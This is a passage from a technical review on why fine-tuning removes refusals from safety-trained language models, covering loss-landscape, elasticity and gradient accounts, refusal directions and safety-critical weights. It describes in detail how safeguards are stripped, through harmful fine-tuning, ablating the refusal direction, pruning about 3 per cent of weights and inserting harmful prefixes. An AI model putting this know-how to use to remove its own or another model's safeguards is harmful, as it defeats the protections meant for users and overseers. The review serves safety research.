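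Separately trained networks often have a high barrier on the straight line between them, but another path may avoid it. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) greatly reduced the barrier between small GPT-2 models (30 to 50 million parameters) by putting one bend in the path and training the bend's position. Some barriers also result from how the neurons are numbered. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weights but not the outputs, and *BUMP* cites work that removed the barrier by renumbering one network's neurons to match the other's. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies a more general form of this matching to independently trained language models.

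A chat model and its fine-tuned version already share their numbering and nearly all of their training. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that networks with a common early history can be joined by a straight line of low loss. The most relevant measurement on language models is in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), which fine-tuned copies of a model on different tasks using LoRA, a method that restricts weight changes to low-rank matrices. The barrier between copies grew with training but stayed below 0.35 even after five times the reference training time. The study concludes that the copies never left the pretrained model's basin. If safety fine-tuning stays in that basin too, there may be no barrier between a model that refuses and one that does not. But a common starting point does not guarantee the absence of a barrier, and *AlphaWiSE* (2026) stresses that the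 barrier must be measured for each pair.

For refusals, the relevant path runs from the chat model to its harmfully fine-tuned version, with the loss measured on the harmful examples. The usual formula for a barrier subtracts the average loss at the two ends from the highest loss along the path, which would mislead here because the ends differ so much. If the loss falls steadily from 3 to 1, the formula gives a barrier of 3 − 2 = 1, even though the loss never rises. Only a rise above the starting loss could act as a barrier. A straight line between the two models that never rises above the starting loss would prove that at least one path has no barrier, but a rise along that line would not rule out other paths without one.

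### How a curved path reaches the sensitive directions

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain why fine-tuning on a harmless task sometimes damages refusals, which should almost never happen if it moved the weights in a random direction. They argue, without invoking barriers or noise, that gradient descent follows a curved path, which can start at right angles to the directions that refusals are sensitive to and then turn toward them.

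They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses, and they assume that the model matches the ideal exactly before fine-tuning. The damage is then a KL divergence, and for small changes Δ in the weights it is

damage ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output distribution reacts to movement in each direction. Their theory applies when three conditions hold together:

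- **Low-rank sensitivity.** F is large in a few directions and close to zero in all others.
- **Initial orthogonality.** At the start, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, at a rate of at least γ.

After a short time t, the change in the weights is

Δ ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g,

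where g is the initial gradient and H contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. By the second condition, the first term hardly touches the sensitive directions. The second term does, so the drift into them grows as t². Damage depends on the square of the drift and therefore grows as t⁴.

Two weights, x and y, are enough to show this. Suppose the damage to refusals is 50y², which depends only on y, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.1xy. Starting from x = y = 0, the loss falls fastest along x alone. But as x grows, the loss also begins to slope in the y direction, with a steepness of 0.1x. Since x grows roughly as t, y grows roughly as 0.05t² and the damage as 0.125t⁴. The damage is about 0.125 at time 1 and about 2 at time 2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. On a graph, this could look like a sudden collapse after a quiet period, though the curve is smooth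 throughout.

The law holds at best within a window of time. If the initial gradient has even a small component in the sensitive directions, the drift at first grows in proportion to t and the damage in proportion to t². In the example, an initial slope of 0.01 along y dominates the drift until t = 0.2. Eventually, the terms left out of the expansion dominate.

The published proof also has a gap, because it leaves an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ at short times. The gap can be partly closed in the ideal case, where the starting direction has no first-order effect on the outputs. The damage is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. A t³ term would make it negative if one followed the path backwards from the start, so this term must vanish. The t⁴ term remains, but its coefficient also depends on how the outputs curve along the starting direction. Springer and colleagues leave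 out this curvature, which could in principle cancel the effect.

The quadratic measure of damage assigns the same value to equal movements away from the ideal in opposite directions, even if one of them makes the model refuse more. The theory can therefore explain why harmless training changes refusals, but not why it should turn them into compliance.

### Tests of the curvature theory

Springer and colleagues checked for low-rank sensitivity by estimating F from 100 safe responses, after compressing the gradient of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. They found a few large eigenvalues (the strengths of the reaction in the main directions) followed by a steep drop. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so much of the drop was guaranteed, and only the steepness within the first 100 is informative.

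They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the changes in the weights. Another language model rated the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' responses to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. When they trained all the weights, the overlap score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. It missed a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that earlier researchers had selected for their harmful effect, even though training on this set raised Llama's harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70. When they trained with LoRA instead, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

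The overlap score uses the weights after fine-tuning, so it can show that movement in sensitive directions correlates with harm, but not that curvature caused the movement. Springer and colleagues did not compute γ, because the second derivatives take too much computation, and they did not track damage over time, so nobody has yet tested the fourth-power prediction. They also state that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but in their table Llama scored 1.10 after LoRA training on either of two harmless datasets, marginally below its starting score.

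### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the distribution they learned in pretraining, a property they call *elasticity*. They treat a language model as a text compressor. A model that assigns a text probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so a text with probability 1/1,024 takes about 10 bits. Better prediction therefore produces shorter codes.

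Ji and colleagues consider a model of limited capacity that has to compress three datasets together: a huge one from pretraining, a small one from safety training, and an even smaller one from later fine-tuning. They prove, under assumptions about how the texts are distributed, that adding fine-tuning data worsens the compression of both earlier datasets. Compression of the safety data worsens faster, by a factor of roughly the ratio of the pretraining dataset's size to the safety dataset's. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, compression worsens about 10,000 times as fast for the safety data as for the pretraining data.

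They compare this to two springs joined end to end. Both feel the same force, so the softer one stretches more:

k₁ Δl₁ = k₂ Δl₂.

The stiffness k corresponds to the size of a dataset, and the stretch Δl to the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset.

The large ratio depends on the assumptions, including that texts follow a heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution and that the model captures only the first few levels of the tree of possible responses. If the three datasets shared no text and the model could represent the whole tree, the new data would reduce the probability of every earlier text by the same factor, and both fits would worsen equally. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as their main theoretical limitation.

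The theorem also describes a model fitted to all the data at once, whereas real training goes through the datasets in order. During training on the last dataset, the size of the first affects the gradient only through its effect on the weights. Unlike a stretched spring, which contracts when released, a fine-tuned model doesn't change until someone trains it again.

The experiments are more persuasive than the analogy, though some of the results have other possible explanations. To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on text from later ones (forwards) and later versions on text from earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on safety data, for example, training between the first two versions gave a loss of 0.273 backwards and 0.281 forwards.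 But loss depends partly on how predictable the text is, so the earlier versions may have generated more predictable text.

To test for rebound, they trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The lower final safety is the important result, because any set of curves that level off at the same floor would be expected to fall faster from a higher start. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining (2 to 3 trillion tokens).

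Unsafe examples are a poor test of whether models return to the pretraining distribution, because they would push any model towards unsafe answers. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used harmless data instead. The researchers drew three sets of 3,000 examples from 15,000 ordinary instructions, one with large gradients, one with moderate gradients and one chosen at random, and fine-tuned two chat models on each set.

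| Model and selection | Attack success rate (%) | Safety basin score | KL to base model | KL to chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, before | 2.1 | 78.5 | | |
| Large gradients | 18.4 | 48.8 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Random | 12.7 | 57.0 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Middling gradients | 5.8 | 65.5 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 3.2 | 67.7 | | |
| Large gradients | 15.1 | 48.9 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random | 9.8 | 52.8 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
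| Middling gradients | 4.9 | 59.3 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples with large gradients did the most damage and brought the outputs closer to the base model's than other examples did, as elasticity predicts. But Llama's outputs were still much closer to the chat model's. The direction of movement also has a simpler explanation. Bach and colleagues found that these examples tended to have short answers, which clash with the chat model's wordy style. Training on them undoes a habit that the base model may never have had, which would move the outputs towards the base model's without any general pull towards pretraining.

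### A rebound force and a driving force

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive the change in safety from the training gradient itself. The simplest case has responses of one token and no interaction between the logits of different tokens. Let S be the probability of a safe token, π₊ and π₋ the model's distributions over tokens given that the token is safe or unsafe, and p the distribution in the training data. With learning rate η, one step changes the log-odds of a safe response by η times the sum of

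driving force = Σ p (π₊ − π₋) and

rebound force = −S Σ π₊² + (1 − S) Σ π₋².

The driving force is positive if the training data resemble the model's safe responses more than its unsafe ones. The rebound force depends only on the model. Each sum of squares measures how narrow a distribution is. It equals 1 for a single stock phrase and 0.1 for ten equally likely phrases.

For example, suppose S is 0.98, unsafe responses are spread evenly over ten tokens, and the training data consists of tokens the model almost never produces, so the driving force is close to zero. If the model has only one way of refusing, the rebound force is −0.98 + 0.002 = −0.978. If it has ten equally likely ways, the force is −0.096, about a tenth as strong. This is because training on unrelated data lowers each token's logit in proportion to its probability, so the logit of each of the ten refusals falls a tenth as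 much as that of a single dominant refusal.

This account is more precise than the spring analogy, but "rebound" is too strong a name for what the formula describes. If the training data match the model's own outputs, the two forces cancel exactly, so the rebound force cannot move the model by itself. Its formula also contains no term for the base model or pretraining. When safe and unsafe responses are equally narrow, the force pushes S towards one half, whatever the base model did. So if a model returns to its earlier behaviour, the new training data must have moved it there.

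For longer responses, the formula sums over positions and includes a kernel, which describes how training in one context changes the logits in another. Huang and colleagues assume that the kernel's structure stays roughly constant during fine-tuning. The factor that can favour early tokens is S(1 − S), evaluated at each position. It is near zero once the text so far has largely determined whether the response will end safely, so small changes at later tokens hardly affect how often the model is safe. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that early tokens matter more because the text leading up to them is more probable. But while each longer opening is less probable, there are more of them, and the probabilities of all openings of a given length add up to one.

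They took base models with some training in following instructions and trained them on 8,192 safe responses, then on unsafe ones. Safety rates quickly returned to the starting level, however long the safe training had lasted. Models trained to give harmful advice likewise soon stopped giving it when trained on good advice.

Huang and colleagues tested the role of narrowness with four sets of safe responses to the same prompts: one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary refusals from another model, and those refusals rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower sets reached lower safety rates. They also lost safety faster when starting from the same safety rate, even when the later training used only ordinary instructions. This agrees with the formula, but a single short sentence also gives the model far less to learn than a full response, so narrowness may not be the only cause.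 Huang and colleagues could not measure either force directly and present their results as consistency checks.

### Faster relearning

The clearest evidence about memory comes from a third stage of training. Huang and colleagues stopped the unsafe training when each model's safety rate was back within half a percentage point of its original level, so all the models refused about equally often. When they trained the models on the safe responses again, those with more safe training earlier relearned faster. The same held for harmful advice and for positive or negative film reviews.

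They also measured the log-probability per token that the matched models gave to the original safe responses. For Gemma-2-2B, it was −1.376 before any safe training. After safe training and then enough unsafe training to cancel its effect on behaviour, it was −1.152 with 128 steps of safe training and −1.041 with 1,024. In the 1,024-step case, each token of a safe response was on average about 40 per cent more probable than in the original model, although the model was no safer. Two further runs gave nearly the same figures.

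A complete return to the pretraining distribution would have erased this difference. Huang and colleagues attribute the memory to the distributions π₊ and π₋, which can stay changed after S has returned to its old value. Shallow safety alignment may explain how. Unsafe training makes the model unlikely to open with a refusal but trains it little on what follows such an opening, so much of what it has learned about continuing a refusal can survive. Relearning then mostly requires making the first few tokens of a refusal likely again. The measurement fits this explanation but does not test it, because it averages over whole responses and so does not show which tokens had kept their higher probability.

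### Comparison with real glasses

Glasses also have memory, but in the form of ageing. Researchers look for ageing in neural networks by training for a waiting time and then measuring how far the weights move from their values at the end of that time.

*Comparing Dynamics* (2018), by Baity-Jesi and colleagues, found ageing only during part of training. For a while, the weights moved more slowly the longer training had lasted, but later their motion depended on training time only through changes in the strength of the noise. In the p-spin glass, ageing continues even when the energy has almost reached its final value. The noise in training also depends on the weights, whereas the noise in a glass at fixed temperature has constant strength. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023), a review, describes glass-like ageing in networks with too few parameters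 for their data.

*Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (Kerr Winter and Janssen, 2024) removed the difference in noise by adding thermal noise of constant strength. Its image classifiers aged at low temperatures, and correlations between early and late weights decayed as a power law, as one theory of glasses predicts. But the networks lacked the extreme slowing down that defines a glass, since their relaxation times did not diverge at any temperature above zero. The weights also showed no caging, the trapping of each particle by its neighbours that is typical of glasses.

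Networks designed to resemble physical systems come closer. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) reports that the energy of a deep network made of spins falls with the logarithm of time, as in the random-energy model. The network's central layers reached equilibrium, while those near the input and output remained stuck. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) studied networks that grok, meaning they memorise their training examples first and start to generalise much later. Copies of a network that separated at the start of training drifted apart, but copies that separated after 100 or 1,000 steps stayed nearly identical for a long time. The paper presents this as evidence of a glass, but an ordinary ferromagnet also ages, so this dependence on waiting time does not by itself establish a glass.

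These studies used image classifiers and other small networks, not safety-trained language models. In the safety experiments, the closest counterpart to ageing would be refusals that are harder to remove after longer safety training. Instead, Ji and colleagues found that longer safety training led to a faster initial loss, and Huang and colleagues found a rapid return however long the training lasted. Neither experiment is a proper test of ageing, because longer training also made the models safer to begin with, but neither gives any sign that refusals settle into place as a glass does.

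### Thermal escape, forced drift or elastic return

Thermal escape fits the fine-tuning results worst. When harmful fine-tuning begins, a chat model is already on a steep slope of the loss, and six steps remove most refusals. The model's weights may have been in a valley of the loss on the safety data, but the new data define a different loss, which need not have a valley there.

For harmful data, the best description is the simplest form of forced drift, in which the gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues treat this as a separate case, where drift is proportional to t and damage to t². Qi and colleagues measured a fairly steady early rise in the log-odds of harmful answers, which agrees with this description.

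For harmless data, the cause is less clear, and two of the accounts have trouble explaining the effect of warm-up. The curvature theory assumes infinitely small steps. In that limit, gradually raising the learning rate changes how fast the weights move but not their path, so the final damage should be about the same with or without warm-up. Yet in the Llama-2 experiments, warm-up prevented most of the damage from training on summaries. Thermal escape doesn't explain this well either, because warm-up lasted only ten steps and the weights could have escaped during the hundreds of steps that followed at the full learning rate.

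The damage in that case seems to come from a few early steps that are too large and move the weights off the path that smaller steps would follow. Step size cannot be the whole explanation, since Bach and colleagues report that capping the size of the gradient did not protect their models enough. Curvature may also contribute, but measuring it would require a run with small steps.

Elastic return describes some of the change in the outputs, which move part of the way back towards the base model's, but not the change in the weights. If harmful fine-tuning simply reversed safety training, its direction would have a cosine of −1 with the alignment direction, but Yang and colleagues found a value close to zero. Forced drift can explain the outputs' partial return without any elastic force, because unsafe answers and terse task data both resemble a base model's writing more than a chat model's.

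## What training signals and internal features explain without disorder

Gradients account for most of what happens when fine-tuning removes refusals, and they may also explain why safety fine-tuning is shallow. Several groups have derived the concentration of its effects in a response's early tokens from the training objective, without using energies, barriers or random landscapes. Others have searched inside models for the features and weights that produce refusals. If this work explains the same facts as disordered-systems physics, the physics is useful only if it adds to that explanation.

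### Little left to learn after the opening

When supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a token, the gradient on that token's logit is one minus its current probability, so the model learns almost nothing from a token it already expects. If each position allows only a refusing token and an answering token, the base model might refuse with probability 0.20 at the opening, as in the earlier example, but continue a refusal with probability 0.99 once it has begun. The gradient on the refusing token's logit is then 0.80 at the opening and 0.01 at the next position. The opening therefore gets 80 times as strong a signal as a later token, even though the training example contains the whole refusal.

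In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues built a theorem on this effect. By their definition, a base model has *autoregressive consistency* on a set of responses if, for every response and every ε > 0, there is a position after which

p(next token | prompt and response so far) > 1 − ε.

The proof works with the softmax Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the token probabilities with respect to the logits. If the next token has a probability above 1 − ε, the squared entries of this matrix add up to less than 2ε. The gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the weights is then smaller than

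C √(2ε) / (1 − ε),

where C limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights. In the two-token example, the size of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 0.32 at the opening and 0.02 afterwards. The bound on it for ε = 0.01 is √0.02, or 0.14, which is loose but still well below the value at the opening.

A small gradient leaves the late predictions nearly unchanged, so they are still confident at the next training step, and Lyu and colleagues use this to extend the argument to a whole training run. The argument also applies to DPO, whose gradient combines the same terms for the preferred refusal and the rejected answer.

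### When the probability is one half

Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, assign to the actual next token, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off near 0.5, whereas the theorem assumes a value near 1. They accept that this supports only a "soft analogue" of their assumption, but point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do equally well.

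The gap removes the guarantee. At ε = 0.5, the bound on a late token's gradient is 2C, which rules nothing out because no token's gradient can exceed about 1.41C, even if the model assigns that token zero probability. Direct calculation gives an average gradient of about 0.5 on a late token's logit, compared with 0.8 at the opening in the example. A hundred-token refusal has far more late positions than early ones, so the late positions could easily have the larger combined effect.

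The theorem also applies only if training moves the weights a limited distance. Under this limit, if late predictions must stay within 0.01 of the base model's, any equally sensitive prediction can move by at most 0.07, measured as the distance between its lists of probabilities before and after training. Raising the probability of a refusing opening from 0.20 to 0.98 is a move of 1.10. The theorem therefore does not apply to a training run that makes the model refuse unless early logits respond over 15 times as strongly to the weights as late ones do.

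A weaker version of the argument may still hold. The probability of a late token is the chance that the text remains a refusal multiplied by the chance of this particular wording if it does. Base models given a refusal opening rarely go on to answer, so the first factor is already close to one. Training on late tokens would then mainly teach the model how to word a refusal. This fits the earlier finding that late differences between chat and base models mostly concern punctuation, formatting and common words. Lyu and colleagues did not prove this version, and testing it would require measuring the first factor at each position.

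### Refusals that turn late

Autoregressive consistency should sustain harmful text as well as refusals. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat with some additional ordinary safety training failed to return to refusing in 77 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the passage's length. The figures were 75 to 84 per cent when the passage came at the start, so the refusal already written gave no measurable protection.

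This is evidence against a deep refusal basin in the space of outputs, because a system in such a basin should tend to return after a push, and should be at least as hard to dislodge after a long refusal as after none. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a large enough push will move a system out of any basin. The percentages are also probably too high, because Lyu and colleagues counted a success whenever the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

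Training the model to recover from harmful openings reduced failures to 4–21 per cent when the harmful passage came at the start, but only to 18–34 per cent when it came at a random point. Training with harmful passages throughout the refusal reduced failures at random points to 3–6 per cent. Recovery therefore depends partly on where training required it, as expected if the training signal determines its depth.

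### Where harm is still undecided

RLHF needs a separate argument because it trains on the model's own responses rather than on supplied refusals. Young derives one from the expected harm of a response given its first t tokens. The training gradient at position t equals the covariance between this expected harm and the derivative of the chosen token's log-probability. A position therefore gets a training signal only to the extent that the choice of token there changes the expected harm.

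Young calls the average squared change in expected harm at a position its *harm information*. Added up over all positions, it equals the variance of harm across responses. Suppose a base model opens by answering 80 per cent of the time, and recovers at one later token in 1 per cent of those cases. The total harm information is 0.165, of which the opening contributes 0.157 and the later token 0.008. If training then reduces the share of responses that open by answering to 2 per cent, the later token contributes only 0.0002, a fortieth of its earlier value, because the model seldom reaches it.

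For weak training, Young also proves that the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to the harm information there. The bound takes the same form for the first five tokens as for later ones. If a model writes an assessment and then a decision, harm stays undecided until the decision, which is roughly where the divergence peaked in the models that Ma and colleagues trained. This gives Young's account an advantage over one based only on the number of tokens.

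Young's remedy adds a penalty for failing to recover after harmful text. At positions where harm is already settled, the exact optimum under this penalty raises the log-odds of a recovery token by μγ^(t−1). Here μ is the strength of the penalty, and γ is a discount on later positions, which the developer chooses to set the depth of the effect. With μ = 7 and γ = 0.9, a recovery token with a base probability of 1 per cent rises to 50 per cent at the fifth token, but only to 2.5 per cent at the twentieth.

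### Incomplete learning

In November 2025, Bach and colleagues proposed another reason for weak gradients at later positions. In their account, safety fine-tuning begins to change the model's preferences throughout the response but does not finish changing them at later positions. They argue that later tokens depend on longer chains of computation, which dilute the gradient, and that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

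The first cause is doubtful for a transformer, because the prediction at every position passes through the same number of layers. Pretraining also sums the loss over tokens, yet it does not leave late tokens badly predicted. Recovery training best distinguishes the two accounts. It uses an ordinary token-by-token loss, so if the structure of training causes the gradient to weaken along the response, the gradient should weaken just as much here. If the late gradient is weak only because the base model already predicts the right token, an unexpected refusal deep in the response should produce a strong gradient. Qi and colleagues changed late behaviour greatly with 256 harmful instructions, which favours the explanation by Lyu and colleagues.

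Bach and colleagues detect unfinished learning by counting *base-favoured tokens*, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. After harmful prompts with a harmful opening, they counted about 45 at the first positions and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless prompts. But probabilities add up to one, so any training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, and base-favoured tokens would remain even after perfect training. The count is also highest at the start, where safety fine-tuning has changed the model most. It seems to measure how much two models differ, and the Llama 3.1 base model and Llama 3 chat model compared here also differ in their pretraining.

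### A direction for refusing

The training accounts explain where in a response the model changes, but not which internal features change. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal in chat models. According to *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), they calculated this direction as the difference between the average activations for prompts the model refuses and for prompts it answers. Removing the direction from the activations made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, according to *Minionese* (2026).

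Later work found more structure. *Minionese* also describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, at different tokens of the prompt. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability, and because the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, but steering the model along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that the different kinds share a core set of features, while features specific to each kind shape the style of the refusal.

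In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict which would succeed from the activations at the last token of the prompt. On balanced data, where guessing is right half the time, accuracy was above 80 per cent for three models and at least 70 per cent for two others. When they left one attack method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically below 70 per cent, and often below chance. Interventions based on small non-linear probes changed behaviour more, and more reliably, than those based on linear ones.

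These results can be reconciled if several features feed into a common decision to refuse. Different attacks may weaken different features, so a probe trained on one attack misses another. Adding or removing the common component still changes whether the model refuses under either attack, so the single direction can control refusal well without fully describing what determines it.

### Three per cent of the weights

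Evidence from the weights is similarly mixed. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) identified weights in Llama-2 chat models that matter for safety but not for general usefulness. They made up about 3 per cent of all weights, and removing them destroyed the models' safety but preserved their usefulness. The critical share was 2.5 per cent when measured by ranks, the separate directions within each weight matrix. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites other work that traced safety to small sets of components, including 50 attention heads in Llama models and 5 per cent of neurons with over 90 per cent of the causal effect on safety.

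If safety depends on only 3 per cent of the weights, its fragility is easier to understand, though in a model with 7 billion weights that is still about 200 million. The researchers also chose these weights because removing them should damage safety and little else. Ordinary fine-tuning does not select weights this way, so the result shows that a damaging change exists but not that fine-tuning will produce it.

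In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models for a part of weight space specific to safety and found none. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and ranked the directions in the difference by strength. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems, harmful answers or a mixture, and kept or removed the part of the update that lay along the strongest directions.

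For Llama-3.2-1B, harmful fine-tuning raised the average harmfulness rating from 2.80 to 4.07 on a 1-to-5 scale. Keeping only the part of the update along the top three quarters of the alignment directions gave a rating of 3.66, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. The alignment directions were slightly more effective than random ones, both for this harmful fine-tuning and for learning mathematics.

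Training on a mixture containing 20 per cent harmful examples raised Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics from 0.61 to 0.73 and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. Removing half of the directions, strongest first, lowered accuracy to 0.65 and harmfulness to 1.69. This reversed about two thirds of the gain in accuracy and slightly less than three fifths of the rise in harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind cannot protect safety without a comparable loss of usefulness. That may be too strong, because they edited the updates after training. Yang and colleagues constrained the updates during training, when the model could still find another way to learn the task, and accuracy fell by only one point.

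Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations for mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts. The main directions of variation sometimes overlapped more between harmful and harmless prompts than between the two harmful sets. A refusal direction could still exist despite this result. If two sets of activations shared 99 of their 100 main directions, their overlap would be 0.99, and the remaining direction could still separate them perfectly. Prompts about different topics vary in many ways unrelated to safety, and a measure dominated by that variation can easily miss one small component.

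### Safety routing

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, investigated where in a model fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety. They propose that safety fine-tuning mainly teaches the last layers to route an existing representation of harm to a refusal, and that later fine-tuning breaks this route but leaves the representation in place. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both as released and after further safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned each version on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca for five passes.

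Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, followed by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25 per cent. Both figures are in per cent.

| Version of Llama | Before | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 / 68.6 | 75.4 / 55.0 | 2.4 / 68.2 |
| 256 safety examples | 0 / 66.5 | 85.7 / 52.5 | 24.5 / 67.5 |
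| 10,000 safety examples | 0 / 63.1 | 59.6 / 47.2 | 11.0 / 65.3 |

Harmless data damaged safety far more here than in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. But training all the weights also lowered general knowledge scores by 14 to 16 points, so the damage was not limited to safety. LoRA hardly changed general knowledge and preserved much more of the safety, but attack success still reached 31 to 59 per cent after 5,000 examples.

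Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few examples with gradients opposed to safety cause the damage. For the version with 256 safety examples, attack success was 83.0 per cent with randomly chosen examples. Choosing the 100 least conflicting examples lowered it to 54.2 per cent with one selection method and 61.8 per cent with a second. For the version with 10,000 safety examples, the second method raised attack success from 63.4 to 70.6 per cent. Conflicting gradients can worsen the damage, but they are not necessary for it.

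Part of the evidence for the last layers is *sharpness*, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which Guo and colleagues estimated from the gradients of 100 refusals. After harmless fine-tuning, sharpness in one of the last layer's weight matrices rose 11.2-fold, compared with only 1.2-fold for science questions. However, the gradient for a refusing token is larger when the model assigns that token a lower probability. If the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.20, the squared gradient on the token's logit rises from 0.0004 to 0.64, or 1,600-fold. The loss of refusals alone would therefore raise the measured sharpness. This does not explain why the middle layers became flatter, so the location of the changes may still be informative.

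Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one at the position where the response begins. Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9 per cent of the difference between the logits for refusing and complying. Only a rescaling and the conversion into logits follow the last layer, so copying its output was almost certain to restore most of the difference. Reading the intermediate layers as if they were the last was more informative. In the damaged model, the logit for refusing still rose through the middle and late layers, but the logit for complying rose earlier and further.

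Ten safety examples repaired the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, bringing attack success back to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Supplying a refusal opening, without any training, lowered attack success from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent for one version of Llama and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent for another. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that safety-relevant representations survive. But base models also continue refusals when given the opening, so this test does not show that anything from safety fine-tuning survived. The rapid relearning is better evidence that something did, and it agrees with the memory that Huang and colleagues found.

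### Which facts this explains

The training accounts explain the concentration in early tokens better than any of the physical models, none of which represents both a token's position and the effect of training. The training accounts are also compatible with the early peak between two copies with the same weights, which can reflect the same uncertainty that produces harm information.

The loss of refusals within six steps follows from the same softmax arithmetic. If an opening that answers the request has a probability of 0.02, its logit gets a gradient of 0.98, close to the maximum. In a two-token model, the log-odds of answering then rise at a speed proportional to one minus the probability of answering. When fitted to the measured 1.5 per cent at the start and 76.4 per cent after four steps, this model gives 38 per cent after two steps and 87 per cent after six, compared with the 22.4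 and 87.9 per cent that Qi and colleagues measured. It misses part of the initial delay but reproduces the S-shape and the final slowdown without assuming a barrier. It cannot explain why recovery training protects so poorly against harmful data, beyond the fact that such data can also reverse what the language model learned at later tokens.

Li and colleagues give another reason why so little harmful data is enough. Using an artificial world of drugs and their effects, they trained small models to give medical information but refuse requests for a drug that causes a given injury. Even after they had removed all text leading from an injury to a drug, harmless fine-tuning made the model answer 43.2 per cent of such requests, because it had inferred the connection from safe text. Adding regular safety verdicts to the pretraining text lowered this to 2.2 per cent. Fine-tuning therefore only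 has to stop the model from withholding harmful knowledge it already has.

The accounts place the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data at the opening of the response, but they do not predict its size. The size varies with the learning rate, warm-up and whether all the weights can change. Saying that the route is broken also does not explain why only some harmless datasets damage it.

Under repeated attempts, however, survival across a set of prompts depends on how their unsafe rates are distributed. Neither the gradient theorems nor the refusal direction predicts the shape of that distribution.

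Training may help create that spread. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the rewards for the model's responses vary little. If a safe response earns 1 and an unsafe one 0, the rewards for a prompt with an unsafe rate of 0.001 hardly vary. In the two-token case, each tenfold reduction in the unsafe rate takes about ten times as much training as the one before, so small rates fall slowly. How small they get would depend on each prompt's starting point and on how much it benefits from training on other prompts. Applying this result to refusals is a conjecture, and the distribution of unsafe rates across prompts would still have to be measured.

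### One direction and many valleys

Experiments in which one direction largely controls refusal do not rule out a rugged landscape with many valleys. A strong enough magnetic field aligns nearly every spin in a spin glass, however many valleys there were without the field. Adding a large component along that direction to the activations could likewise override a complicated mechanism without revealing its structure.

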